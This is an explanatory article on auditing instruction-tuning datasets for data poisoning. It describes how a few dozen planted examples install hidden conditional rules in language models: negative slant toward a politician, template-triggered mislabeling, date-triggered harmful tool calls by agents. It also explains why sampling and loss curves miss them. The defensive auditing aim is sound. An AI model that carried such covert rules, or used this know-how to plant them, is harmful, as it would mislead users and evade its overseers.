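# Auditing instruction-tuning datasets for implanted standing instructions and conditional behaviors

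## What is an implanted standing instruction, and what can an auditor examine?

An implanted standing instruction is a rule that a language model follows whenever a certain condition holds, even though nobody has stated it in the conversation. The model learned the rule in training, from examples that someone secretly added to the data to teach it. A company that builds an assistant on a public dataset might notice, months later, that the assistant describes one politician slightly less favorably than others, and find nothing in its own prompts or code to explain it. Auditors try to find such rules before the model goes into use. Their success depends on what triggers the rule and which materials they can examine.

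### Instruction tuning

A pretrained language model continues text. Given "The capital of the United States is", an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, it produces likely next words until it emits an end marker or reaches a length limit. Instruction tuning trains the model further so that it answers requests. The developer collects pairs of instructions and responses, usually from many tasks, and trains the model to produce the response when it is given the instruction. The pairs can be short. In one from *Homeopathic Learning* by Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), a user called Alice writes "Give me the name of a bird species", and the response is "Sharp-shinned Hawk". A working dataset holds thousands of pairs on many subjects. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 52,000 pairs and reported that reproducing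 the result would cost less than $600.

Training adjusts the model's weights to lower a number called the loss. For an instruction x and a response of n tokens (words or pieces of words) y₁ … yₙ, the loss is

L = −(1/n) · Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token of the response, given the instruction and the response so far. According to No Starch Press' *The Craft of Post-Training* (2026), a loss of 2.3 means that the model gives the correct token a probability of about 0.1, and a loss of 1.8 means about 0.165. Developers typically leave the tokens of the instruction out of the sum, since the user will supply those.

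"Correct" here means only that the token appears in the dataset. The loss doesn't measure truth, fairness, or what the developer intended. If every response about a certain company is negative, then being negative about that company lowers the loss, so training pushes the model toward it.

### The rule that nobody typed

Yan, Yadav and colleagues (2023), in *Backdooring Instruction-Tuned Large Language Models with Virtual Prompt Injection*, gave the standing instruction its formal definition. The attacker chooses a trigger scenario Xₜ, which is a set of requests with something in common. Nobody could list them all, so a short description such as "discussing Joe Biden" stands in for the list. The attacker also chooses a virtual prompt p, an ordinary sentence of instruction. A model M carries the standing instruction if, for any request x,

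M(x) = response to x ⊕ p, if x belongs to Xₜ

M(x) = response to x, otherwise

The sign ⊕ means that p follows x in the same message. The user sends only x and nobody adds p to it, but the model answers as though the user had sent x ⊕ p.

In the main example, p is "Describe Joe Biden negatively." When a user asks for an analysis of Biden's health care plan, the model answers as if the request ended with p. It answers questions about other subjects normally. Each poisoned training pair contains a request without p and a response that a person or another model wrote to follow p. Because p appears nowhere in the dataset, a text search won't find it. A few dozen poisoned pairs among 52,000 were enough to shift the model's tone.

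The steered answers are subtler than the prompt suggests. Yan and colleagues asked an unpoisoned Alpaca model and a steered one for an overview of Biden's stance on gun violence prevention. The unpoisoned model called Biden a strong supporter with a comprehensive plan and listed the measures. The steered model listed some of the same measures, then added that many critics find them insufficient and that Biden has not done enough. On a scale from −5 to +5, a rater model scored the sentiment of the unpoisoned answer at +4 and the steered answer at −2, but it rated their quality almost equally (8 and 7 out of 10). Any sentence of the steered answer could appear in a fair newspaper. On another question, about the foreign policy challenges facing the administration, both answers scored a neutral 0. An auditor can therefore see the slant over many answers, but a single question may reveal nothing,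 and a single critical answer is not enough to tell whether an implanted instruction caused it.

Prompt injection is a different attack, despite the similar name. It places the hostile instruction in the model's input. In direct injection, a user types the instruction to get around the model's restrictions; in indirect injection, it arrives in material the model retrieves, such as a web page. Either way, someone who reads the full input can find it. A standing instruction is stored in the model's weights, so it doesn't appear in the input, and the person it affects has typed an innocent question. Yan and colleagues note that a dishonest developer might therefore prefer it to a slanted hidden prompt, which can leak or turn up in a log review.

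A standing instruction is harder to distinguish from a default that a developer trains openly. Yan and colleagues used the same method for a harmless purpose, with reasoning tasks as the trigger scenario and "Let's think step by step" as the virtual prompt. In one test question, a woman's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at $2 each. Ordinary Alpaca put her daily earnings at $16. The model with the trained-in prompt subtracted to get 13 eggs and then 9, and correctly answered $18. The mechanism is the same as in the Biden case, but the cases differ in who chose the rule and whether the people answerable for the model know about it. After an audit finds an unwritten rule, somebody therefore still has to check it against what the developer meant to train.

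### From stickers to topics

Backdoors predate chatbots. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) trained an image classifier to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign when the stop sign carried a certain sticker. Its accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%, so it would have passed a buyer's validation test. Attacks on text followed, and the survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) lists one from 2019 triggered by an inserted sentence and two from 2021 triggered by writing style and by sentence structure. The early attacks on language models mostly targeted classifiers, where the damage is a wrong label, such as a hateful post marked as harmless. Attacks reached instruction-tuned models in 2023, when *Instructions as Backdoors* (Xu, Ma and colleagues) poisoned only the task instructions in a dataset and left the examples and their labels unchanged. Yan and colleagues extended the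 attacks from labels to free text, where the implanted behavior can be anything a one-sentence instruction can describe.

The trigger changed over the same years, and that matters a good deal to anyone who has to search for it.

A fixed string is a word or phrase that must appear in the request. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) cites "SUDO" as an example from the literature, and Xu and colleagues tested rare fragments such as "cf". Strings like these look out of place, so a search for odd tokens may find them. Other fixed strings look ordinary. The trigger in Clarke and colleagues' bird dataset is the name Michael. Requests from Michael get outdated bird names, while requests from Alice or James get current ones.

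A trigger can be the topic of a request, such as a politician, a company, or events after the model's training data ends. In *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026) call these triggers semantic, because the meaning of the request activates them, and call triggers that are fixed strings syntactic.

A task is the kind of work the user asks for. In one experiment by Yan and colleagues, any request for Python code triggered a rule to insert a useless print statement. *PoisonForge* (2026), a benchmark for this kind of poisoning, defines a task by an instruction such as "summarize the following article" and plants a chosen entity, such as a country's name, in the responses to one task. In *Localize-and-Detect*, Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea (2026) audit models with the same kind of task-triggered behavior; one of their target tasks is writing a short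 verse.

When the trigger is a topic or a task, there is no odd token to search for. Honest users need the same words to make their requests, and clean data contains them too. The original Alpaca dataset has 7 instructions that mention Joe Biden and 131 on Python programming, none of them planted. Deleting suspicious words to see whether the answer changes does not help much either. Removing a token like "cf" leaves the meaning of a request intact, so a changed answer reveals the trigger. But removing "Joe Biden" changes what the question is about, so any model would answer it differently.

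The vocabulary in this field is unsettled for the same reason. Yan and colleagues concede that "targeted poisoning" would be a stricter name for their attack than "backdoor", and *Lethe* (2025) classifies topic-activated attacks as "triggerless". All these attacks do have a trigger, but it is not a specific string.

### The measures

An invented example shows how the usual measures are related. A dataset holds 10,000 pairs, 50 of which were planted to make a model speak badly of one politician. The poison count is 50 and the poisoning rate is 0.5%. A developer trains a model on the data, and an evaluator tests it with three sets of 200 requests. Separately, an auditor runs a filter over the 10,000 pairs.

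| Measure | What it counts | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Triggered requests on which the model shows the implanted behavior | 90 of 200 questions about the politician draw a hostile answer: 45% |
| Accuracy on clean inputs | Requests without the trigger that the model answers normally | 198 of 200 general requests: 99% |
| Accuracy on near-miss triggers | Requests that resemble the trigger but fall outside it, and that the model answers normally | 194 of 200 questions about the politician's deputy: 97% |
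| Detection rate | Poisoned items that a method flags | 40 of 50 poisoned pairs: 80% |
| False positive rate | Clean items that a method flags by mistake | 199 of 9,950 clean pairs: 2% |

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, report attack success rate and the two accuracies, which all describe the model. An attacker wants all three to be high. High near-miss accuracy makes the trigger harder for a tester to find, because a guess that comes close to it reveals nothing. For example, only 1.5% of the Biden model's answers about Kamala Harris were negative, though she was the most similar to Biden of the comparison topics that Yan and colleagues tried.

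An attack success rate also needs a baseline. When the implanted behavior is a fixed phrase, the evaluator can count it with a string search, and a clean model will almost never produce it. When the behavior is a tone, the evaluator usually needs another model to classify it, and a clean model's tone already varies by topic. Unpoisoned Alpaca gave negative answers to 10% of the test questions on abortion and 35.5% of those on Donald Trump, so a 35% rate would be alarming for abortion but unremarkable for Trump.

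Detection rate and false positive rate describe how well an audit performs. A detection rate means little without the false positive rate, because a detector that flags every item has a detection rate of 100%. In the example, even a false positive rate of 2% yields 199 false alarms beside 40 true ones, so five in six of the flagged pairs are clean. The audit also misses ten poisoned pairs, which stay in the data. Both rates can also be calculated for whole models instead of pairs. Many methods return a score, and the auditor picks the threshold above which an item counts as suspect. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) have a language model rate the risk of each fine-tuning job from 0 to 10, and they report its detection rate at fixed false positive rates.

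### What the auditor has in hand

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) sorts audits by the auditor's access. A black-box auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access includes the weights and internal activity. Outside-the-box access covers the training data, code and documentation. For implanted instructions, it is practical to ask which of four objects the auditor has: the dataset, the training run, the finished model, or the base model (the model before fine-tuning).

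An auditor with the dataset can read it, search it, trace where its parts came from, and have a language model rate each pair for quality. An auditor who can also run the data through a model can measure how that model reacts to each pair. Before training begins, the method in *GradSentry* (2026) computes each pair's gradient, the push that the pair would give to the weights, and looks for gradients that spread over unusually many directions. Screening of this kind works best when the harm is in single examples, but sometimes the harm depends on a combination of examples. Clarke and colleagues used poisoned pairs that taught a model little or nothing by themselves but produced a backdoor when clean pairs were mixed in for contrast.

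The training run consists of the code, the settings and the checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) describes a family of methods that use these checkpoints to estimate how much each example influenced the result. Other attribution methods work backward from an output. The one in *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) takes an unwanted output and ranks the training examples by how much they contributed to it. This helps after an incident, but an auditor who has not yet triggered the behavior has no such output to trace.

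An auditor who has only the finished model can question it, and one who also has the weights can examine its internal activity or try to reconstruct the trigger. Questioning reveals a conditional behavior only if a question meets the condition. Some of the models that Egler and colleagues tested gave harmful answers only to requests written in a cipher, and looked fairly safe when the same requests came in plain English. Casper and colleagues accordingly count backdoors among the failures that black-box tests do not reliably find. Sun and colleagues observe that trigger reconstruction assumes the trigger is a word or a sequence of words, so it does not cover triggers that are topics or tasks.

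An auditor who has the base model can compare it with the fine-tuned one. Petrowitsch and colleagues compare weights, internal activity and output probabilities before and after fine-tuning, without knowing the trigger or the data. Sun and colleagues use only outputs. They run both models on 141 candidate tasks, pick the tasks on which the predictions diverge most, and look there for phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and never occur in the base model's. However, the difference between the models includes everything the fine-tuning changed, and most of that is legitimate. The comparison also assumes that the base model has no implanted instructions, an assumption Egler and colleagues state openly. A rule that was already there before the fine-tuning would largely cancel out.

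Few auditors have all four objects. A company that sells fine-tuning as a service does, because customers upload their data and the company runs the training. People who download a model from a sharing platform get the weights and can often find the base model, but Das and colleagues point out that they see little of the model's provenance or training data. A customer who uses the model through an API gets only its answers and perhaps the probabilities of a few tokens.

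## How can a few dozen examples teach a model a hidden rule?

An auditor who has the dataset needs to know how much poisoned data to look for. Yan and colleagues published the first figures for standing instructions in 2023. They replaced a random 520 of Alpaca's 52,002 pairs (1%) with poisoned ones, then trained the 7-billion-parameter model on the modified dataset with Alpaca's own script.

The researchers did this for several rules, using a separate model for each. Three rules required a subtly more negative tone, one about Joe Biden, one about OpenAI and one about abortion. Another required a useless print statement in any Python code. For each topic, the researchers had ChatGPT generate 200 test questions, none close in wording to a training question, and then classify the sentiment of each of the model's answers. For the code rule, they used the 164 problems in HumanEval, a standard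 Python test, and searched the answers for the planted line.

| Rule | Ordinary Alpaca | Ordinary Alpaca, rule typed into the request | Poisoned Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about Joe Biden | 0% | 11.0% | 44.5% |
| Negative about OpenAI | 6.0% | 21.0% | 72.0% |
| Negative about abortion | 10.0% | 25.5% | 32.0% |
| Planted line in Python code | 0% | 6.1% | 39.6% |

The poisoned models followed the rule more often than ordinary Alpaca did when the rule was included in Alpaca's prompt. This is because their poisoned training responses came from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that followed such instructions much better than Alpaca. With the rule in its prompt, text-davinci-003 answered negatively on 44.0% of the Biden questions, 76.5% of the OpenAI questions and 34.0% of the abortion questions. The poisoned models came close to these rates. On code, they fell well short of text-davinci-003,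 which inserted the line 95.7% of the time.

Two comparison models show that the model learned the hidden rule best from examples of the rule in its intended setting. The first was trained on the same kind of topic questions with ordinary answers. Its negative rates stayed at 0.5%, 4.0% and 8.5%, so extra exposure to a topic does not create the slant. The second was trained on examples that applied the hidden instruction to randomly chosen requests instead of requests about the topic. Its negative rates reached only 10.5%, 34.5% and 22.0%, and it never inserted the line of code.

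Little changed outside that setting. GPT-4 scored the Biden model's answers to general requests at 5.0 out of 10, against 5.1 for ordinary Alpaca. Yan and colleagues also tested nine neighboring topics for each target. The largest shift was in the model trained against OpenAI, where negative answers about DeepMind rose from 6.2% to 11.5%. The model trained against Biden was negative about Donald Trump only half a percentage point more often than ordinary Alpaca. The planted Python line appeared in 3.0% of answers to Java questions.

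Far fewer than 520 poisoned pairs were enough to have an effect. With 52 pairs, 40% of the answers about Biden were negative, and with 26 pairs, 26% were. Going from 520 to 1,040 pairs added nothing. Some test questions leave no room for a slant, such as the one that asks under which president Biden served as vice president. The code rule took about 260 pairs to show at all and kept getting stronger up to 1,040. It may have been harder to learn because the line could appear anywhere in the code and had nothing to do with the request.

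### Why so few are enough

Every training pair pulls the model's weights in some direction. Part of a poisoned pair's pull is specific to it, for example because the question is about health care or about gun policy. Another part is common to all the poisoned pairs, namely the critical tone about one man. If c stands for the common part and sᵢ for the specific part of pair i, then K pairs together pull with

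K·c + (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K)

When the specific parts point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their sum grows only with the square root of the number of pairs. With 26 pairs, the common part counts 26 times and the specific parts only about five times. This is a simplification, because the pulls change during training, but it explains why a small set of consistent examples can have a larger effect than its size suggests.

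Clean pairs counteract the rule only if they are about the same subject. The model can get better at answering requests for soup recipes without changing how it describes Biden. Twenty-six poisoned pairs are 0.05% of the dataset, but Alpaca originally had only seven instructions about Biden, so the poisoned pairs make up almost 80% of the examples about him.

The model also has little to learn from scratch. Its pretraining data already included plenty of hostile political writing, so the poisoned pairs mainly have to teach it when to write that way. Yan and colleagues suspect that pretraining also explains the differences between topics. People had argued about abortion for decades before the training data was collected, so the model's habits on that subject were more settled and harder to override than its habits on OpenAI, which was a fairly new name.

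The benchmark *PoisonForge* offers a good test of whether a model learns a rule or only repeats what it saw. It fine-tuned 12 models on 1,000 clean pairs and 10 poisoned ones. In one setting, the poisoned pairs were requests for a poem, answered with poems that mentioned years. Those ten poems contained seven different years, but the fine-tuned models used 39 on average, 82% of which had never appeared in the poisoned pairs. The models had learned the general rule of putting a year into poems. An auditor who searched their answers only for the seven original years would have missed most of the effect.

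With people's names, the same procedure led the models to mostly repeat the two or three names they had seen, though they used between four and nine. Years form a small, regular class, so a model can infer the rest from a few examples, but almost anything can be a name.

### Clean data can weaken a rule or sharpen it

If poisoned pairs work because the clean data has little on their topic, adding clean pairs on that topic should weaken their effect. Yan and colleagues tested this with about 260 poisoned pairs, or 0.5% of the dataset, adding up to twice as many clean pairs on the same topic.

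| Clean pairs on the topic, as a share of the dataset | Poisoned share of the pairs on the topic | Negative answers about Biden | Planted line in Python answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None or almost none | About 100% | 44.5% | 29.3% |
| 0.25% | 67% | 29.0% | 17.1% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 21.5% | 14.0% |
| 0.75% | 40% | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1.0% | 33% | 13.0% | 1.2% |

The Biden figures fall almost in proportion to the poisoned share of the topic. If the model simply imitated the mixture of answers it had seen about Biden, the last row would show a third of the original effect, or about 15%. The measured rate was 13%. The code rule's figures fell similarly at first, then much faster.

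This supports the explanation, but adding clean examples is only a partial defense. With two clean pairs for every poisoned one, more than one in eight of the model's answers were still negative, compared with none before the poisoning. A developer can add clean examples for every popular programming language but, as Yan and colleagues point out, not for every subject on which someone might want to slant a model.

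Clean data can also strengthen a hidden behavior, as Clarke and colleagues found with their dataset of bird names. They trained Qwen3-8B on 600 of the poisoned pairs, in which Michael gets outdated names, and tested whether it would behave like a 19th-century person when Michael asked about other things. It did so in 8.1% of its answers. When they added 20,000 of the clean pairs from Alice and James to the training data, the rate rose to 71.9%.

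A small regression model, simplified here from theirs, accounts for the jump. Suppose the old-fashioned manner appears with strength

a·k + b·t

where k is 1 if the request is for a bird name and otherwise 0, and t is 1 if the request comes from Michael and otherwise 0. In every poisoned pair both k and t are 1 and the manner is present. Training on those pairs alone therefore settles only the sum, a + b = 1. It does not settle how much belongs to the task and how much to the name. Clarke and colleagues argue that regularization, the pressure in training toward simpler solutions, assigns most of it to the task. An unrelated question from Michael has k = 0 and t = 1, so it brings out only b, which is small. Alice's clean pairs have k = 1 and t = 0, without the old-fashioned manner. They force a down to 0, and b then has to rise to 1.

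The two results are consistent because the effect of a clean pair depends on whether it contains the trigger. Clean answers about Biden contradict the rule, while clean answers about everything else help the model learn that the rule is specific to Biden. The poisoned Alpaca models had 51,482 clean pairs to provide this contrast.

An auditor who takes the natural approach of training a model on only a suspicious batch of data can therefore miss a hidden rule. In another experiment by Clarke and colleagues, the batch consisted of 5,000 lists of numbers, written for Michael by a model instructed to answer only in German. A student trained on the lists alone never answered in German, however long the training went on. With 100,000 ordinary lists added to the batch, the student answered Michael in German 72.0% of the time.

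### Does the share matter, or the count?

Souly and colleagues tested whether a larger dataset protects against poisoning by varying the amount of clean data and the number of poisoned examples separately. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful questions, and planted poisoned pairs that taught it to comply when three particular Latin words followed the question. Each dataset contained equal numbers of poisoned pairs and harmful questions with a refusal and no trigger. The rest was harmless, and the amount of clean data ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. The researchers repeated each setting five times and took the median.

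The attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned pairs, and a hundred times more clean data made very little difference. The same pattern appeared in GPT-3.5-turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, although that model needed more poisoned pairs. In a further experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo learned a milder behavior, switching to German after the trigger. Success passed 80% between 50 and 90 poisoned pairs, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Those pairs made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and less than 0.1% of the largest.

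For the German experiment, Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the attack success rate, with n for the size of the dataset and β for the poison count:

attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% gives about 32 poisoned pairs at n = 1,000 and about 37 at n = 100,000, so the attacker needs only five more pairs for a dataset a hundred times larger. This slow growth is more reliable than the exact counts, which are both lower than those in the experiment itself. The researchers also warn that slightly different data could have produced a different equation.

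The number of poisoned pairs needed also depends on how the developer trains. With 1,000 examples, Souly and colleagues needed 20 poisoned pairs for 80% success at their highest learning rate (the size of each training step), and 90 at a sixteenth of that rate. The order of the data also mattered. Poison at the very start of fine-tuning was mostly ineffective because the clean training that followed removed its effect.

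In their best-known experiment, they pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on text that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after a trigger string. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. A rise of 50 already meant visibly broken text. With 250 documents the rise was over 200 at every model size, but the attack failed at every size with 100. For the largest model, which was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of its training data.

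People have often quoted that number without its conditions. Anthropic, which carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says in its summary that nobody knows whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviors. Producing gibberish is about the simplest behavior to teach a model, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. They did not show that such a backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

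Later work on agents, models that act by calling tools such as a command line, suggests that complex behaviors take more examples. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied a backdoor that makes an agent add a harmful tool call once the system date reaches a certain year. They trained 161 versions of a 4-billion-parameter model with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and counted the backdoor as installed if it fired on at least 90% of triggered requests. It never installed with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half of the data, but often did with about 1,000 or more. The poisoned share was a poor predictor of success, and runs with 35% to 45% poison succeeded less often than runs with 25% to 35%. This agrees with Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, determines whether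 a backdoor installs, though the amount of clean data here varied only fourfold.

The clean examples still affected whether the backdoors activated without the trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 installed backdoors almost never activated on requests without the trigger. When there were more poisoned examples, this was true of only 7 of 27, and the rest also activated on ordinary requests, where a tester would notice. This is the same contrast effect as with the bird names, but with a harmful action.

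Results from Pallakonda and colleagues show that auditors can't treat a normal loss curve as evidence of clean data. Near the threshold, four runs on the same data differed only in their random seed. Their final training losses were within 0.007 of one another, but their attack success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports that backdoors planted in agents during pretraining were much less effective at low poisoning rates. With 0.1% of the corpus poisoned, the trigger worked on about 20% of prompts by the end of training, when the model had 32 attempts at each. At 0.01% and 0.0005%, it worked on at most 1.4%. Even 0.0005% is three times the rate at which 250 documents were enough to make the 13-billion-parameter model produce gibberish. The comparison rests on single training runs, but it is evidence against using 250 as a general constant.

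Even for one fixed behavior, the number of poisoned examples doesn't determine how often the attack succeeds. In *Pick Your Poison*, Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026) kept the model, the clean data and the number of poisoned examples the same, and success still ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples they used. An auditor therefore can't assume a dataset is safe because it contains fewer poisoned examples than a published count.

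More clean data weakened the rule in the dilution test but not in the experiments where the count of poisoned examples decided the outcome, because the triggers were different. Ordinary data never contains three odd Latin words in a row, so adding more of it brings nothing that contradicts a rule triggered by them. But ordinary data does mention politicians. If Alpaca grew a hundredfold with the same mix of subjects, it would hold about 700 clean instructions that mention Biden, which would outnumber the 260 poisoned pairs. The dilution test suggests that the rule would then be weaker, though none of these experiments checked this directly. Adding clean data would also do little to protect a small company that hardly appears in clean data of any size.

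### Which rules are easiest to plant?

*PoisonForge* kept the number of poisoned examples at 10 and varied nearly everything else, including the task and the kind of entity the responses had to mention. Under the most favorable conditions, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time on 11 of the 12 models, but average success rates varied widely.

| What varied | Setting | Average attack success rate |
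|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a poem from a title | 38.8% |
| | Expand a short summary into a story | 22.0% |
| | Write a story around given facts | 12.3% |
| Planted content | Any year | 77.9% |
| | Any Central American country | 59.4% |
| | Any animal | 51.4% |
| | Any person's name | 12.7% |
| Length of the response | 100 words | 33.7% |
| | 500 words | 26.0% |
| | 1,000 words | 11.4% |

The three groups come from different settings, so the figures can be compared only within a group. In the tests of planted content, each poisoned response mentioned its entity five times, which roughly doubled the success rate compared with one mention. The tests of length used one fixed entity, which appeared once.

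The task matters because some requests leave the writer more freedom. The poem requests averaged three words, while the requests that supplied facts averaged 56, so the facts fixed much of the story in advance. Length matters because a single mention is a smaller part of a long text. The difficulty of writing long texts isn't the only reason, because when the researchers kept task and length the same and changed only where the entity appeared in the poisoned responses, the success rate for long texts moved by 30 to 40 points.

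The low figure for names applies to a rule like "mention some person". When the rule called for one specific name, five mentions per example brought the success rate to 50.4%. Anyone who wants to promote or smear a particular person would use the second kind of rule.

An auditor with limited time can use these patterns to decide where to look first. In *PoisonForge*, a simple statistical model sorted settings into high, medium and low risk using features such as the lengths of the request and response. On two tasks it had not been trained on, it was right 82.6% and 74.7% of the time. But the evidence covers only three creative-writing tasks in English, and most developers would expect the worst harm in other kinds of tasks.

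The training method also made a large difference. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones, gave an average attack success rate of 43.1% on three models. Full fine-tuning, which changes all the weights, gave 4.7%. *PoisonForge* explains the gap by saying that LoRA concentrates the changes, so a weak signal keeps more of its influence. But the full fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times lower, and the results of Souly and colleagues suggest that this alone would make the attack much less effective. Full fine-tuning is not a reliable protection either, since Yan and colleagues used it on Alpaca for their main results.

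Computing the loss on instruction tokens as well as response tokens also helped, reducing average attack success from 38.6% to 17.7%. One model became almost immune, but another improved only slightly.

Larger models were not safer. In *PoisonForge*, attack success was not significantly related to model size between 2 and 32 billion parameters, after accounting for other factors. In earlier LoRA experiments by Yan and colleagues on models from 7 to 65 billion parameters, negative answers about Biden rose with size, from 33.0% to 40.5%.

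In a small follow-up, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 20 raised the success rate in seven of eight settings, in one of them from 4.8% to 28.6%.

### What would a reviewer find by reading at random?

The most obvious audit is to draw a random sample of the data and read it. Suppose a dataset of 100,000 pairs contains 250 poisoned ones. The chance that a random pair is clean is 0.9975, and the chance that m random pairs are all clean is about 0.9975 to the power m. For a 95% chance of meeting at least one poisoned pair, the reviewer has to bring that down to 0.05:

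m = ln 0.05 / ln 0.9975 ≈ 1,197

A statistical shortcut called the rule of three sets the number of pairs to review at 3 divided by the poisoning rate, which here is 3 / 0.0025, or 1,200. At one minute per pair, the review takes 20 hours, and the reviewer can expect to come across about three poisoned pairs.

The same rule also gives an upper limit on the rate when a check finds nothing. Pallakonda and colleagues applied it to a clean model that made no harmful tool calls in 12,000 trials, which puts the true rate below 0.025% with 95% confidence. A reviewer who reads 1,200 pairs and finds no poisoned ones can likewise conclude that the poisoning rate is probably below 0.25%. A dataset of 100,000 pairs could still contain more than 200 poisoned ones, and 50 to 90 were enough to make GPT-3.5-turbo switch languages.

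All this assumes that the reviewer recognizes every poisoned pair in the sample. If the reviewer recognizes only one in ten, the sample has to be ten times as large.

| Poisoned pairs in the dataset | Random pairs to read for a 95% chance of meeting one | The same, if the reviewer recognizes one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 520 in 52,002 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 250 in 100,000 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 52 in 52,002 | 2,900 | 29,000 |
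| 50 in 100,000 | 5,800 | 58,000 |
| 26 in 52,002 | 5,700 | Out of reach: reading everything gives 94% |

The one-in-ten figure is invented, but when Yan and colleagues read their poisoned models' answers, they found the bias hard to identify without outside sources. However, their GPT-4 grader scored the answers about Biden two points lower than ordinary Alpaca's, and a filter based on quality ratings removed most of the poisoned examples in most of their tests.

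Reading the examples grouped by subject would help a human reviewer more than reading them at random. A single critical answer about a politician could pass for an ordinary opinion, so the reviewer would need to see that 26 of 33 answers are critical before the pattern looked deliberate. However, the reviewer would have to group the data by the right property, and a dataset of this kind covers thousands of topics and many kinds of task.

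Some poisoned examples show no visible sign of the rule they teach. Clarke and colleagues taught a model to answer Michael in German by training it on 5,000 number lists. They discarded every response that contained anything other than whole numbers in the requested format, so a reviewer could read all the lists without finding a German word.

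## How do crowdsourced and synthetic data change who can plant such examples?

An auditor who can't recognize a poisoned pair by reading it can still ask who could have planted it. If a company's own staff wrote every pair, there are few suspects. But writing good examples by hand is slow and expensive, so many developers collect them from the public or have another model write them. Public collection lets many strangers each write a few examples. Model-written data involves fewer people, but some of them can influence every example.

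### Routes into data written by people

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning*, distinguish two situations by what a contributor controls. Someone who submits a finished transcript, or a question with its answer, can write both the requests and the responses. When a provider keeps chatbot conversations for training, users write only the requests, and the provider's model writes the responses.

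Open contribution projects accept material from volunteers. OpenAssistant collected conversations for instruction tuning this way, and promptsource, from which Xu and colleagues took their task instructions, collected wordings for existing tasks. Such projects can ask contributors to review one another's work, which works well against spam and careless writing. But a reviewer who sees one fluent answer at a time is unlikely to notice a slant, and an attacker can also sign up as a reviewer.

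Shared chat logs are conversations that users pass on afterward. The developers of the chatbot Vicuna trained it on conversations shared through a service called ShareGPT. Furukawa and Oprea assume that the person who submits a transcript may have written the chatbot's side as well as the user's. WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M contain logs from hosted chatbots, where users control only their requests.

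Paid annotators wrote the questions and solutions in GSM8K, a dataset of math problems. A second annotator can check such a solution by solving the problem again. No equivalent test exists for a description of a politician, so the same workforce could be well supervised when writing math solutions but almost unsupervised when writing political descriptions.

User feedback can change a model without adding any text, because the developer trains it toward the responses that users liked. Attackers have already manipulated products that learn from their users. Xu and colleagues cite poisoning attacks on Gmail's spam filter and on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot from 2016.

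Anyone who downloads a dataset from a public hub has to trust whoever uploaded that copy, as well as the original collectors. For example, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) cites a version of the Pile, a large collection of text for pretraining, that an account named monology posted on the hub Hugging Face as "Pile Uncopyrighted". Nothing suggests a problem with that version, but anyone who uses it relies on the changes the account holder made.

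### Correct answers with a planted instruction

A contributor can implant a conditional behavior without writing any false answers. In their 2023 experiments, Xu and colleagues poisoned four datasets for classifying movie reviews by sentiment, forum posts by whether they contain hate speech, tweets by emotion, and questions by type. They reworded the instruction in a small share of the training examples, as little as 1%, and left the texts and their correct labels unchanged. The new wording appeared only with examples that had the label the attacker wanted, so the model learned to give that label whenever the instruction used that wording.

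On four datasets, the rewritten instruction succeeded on 99.3%, 94.5%, 88.5% and 99.1% of test items that should have received a different label. This result is usually summarized as over 90% on four datasets, which is true of the average but not of the third dataset. The poisoned model's accuracy on ordinary movie reviews was 95.6%, the same as an unpoisoned model's.

The poisoned wording could look like any other task instruction. When Xu and colleagues instead inserted the odd fragment "cf" into the original instructions, success averaged 21.9%. The best of the five methods that altered the texts averaged 46.0%. The researchers suspect that instruction-tuned models are influenced more by the instruction than by the text that follows it. The poisoned models also showed the same behavior on 15 other, unpoisoned datasets.

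These results make instruction templates a priority for review. In a dataset built from templates, one contributor's sentence may accompany thousands of examples, and a reviewer who checks each answer against its text will find them all correct. But templates are few enough for a reviewer to read them all.

### A screening test on contributed data

Furukawa and Oprea studied a contributor who wants the model to reveal what other people contributed. Each poisoned pair contains a request for a question on some topic and an ordinary question as the response. A model trained on these pairs becomes more likely to respond to similar requests with questions from its own training data, including questions the attacker has never seen.

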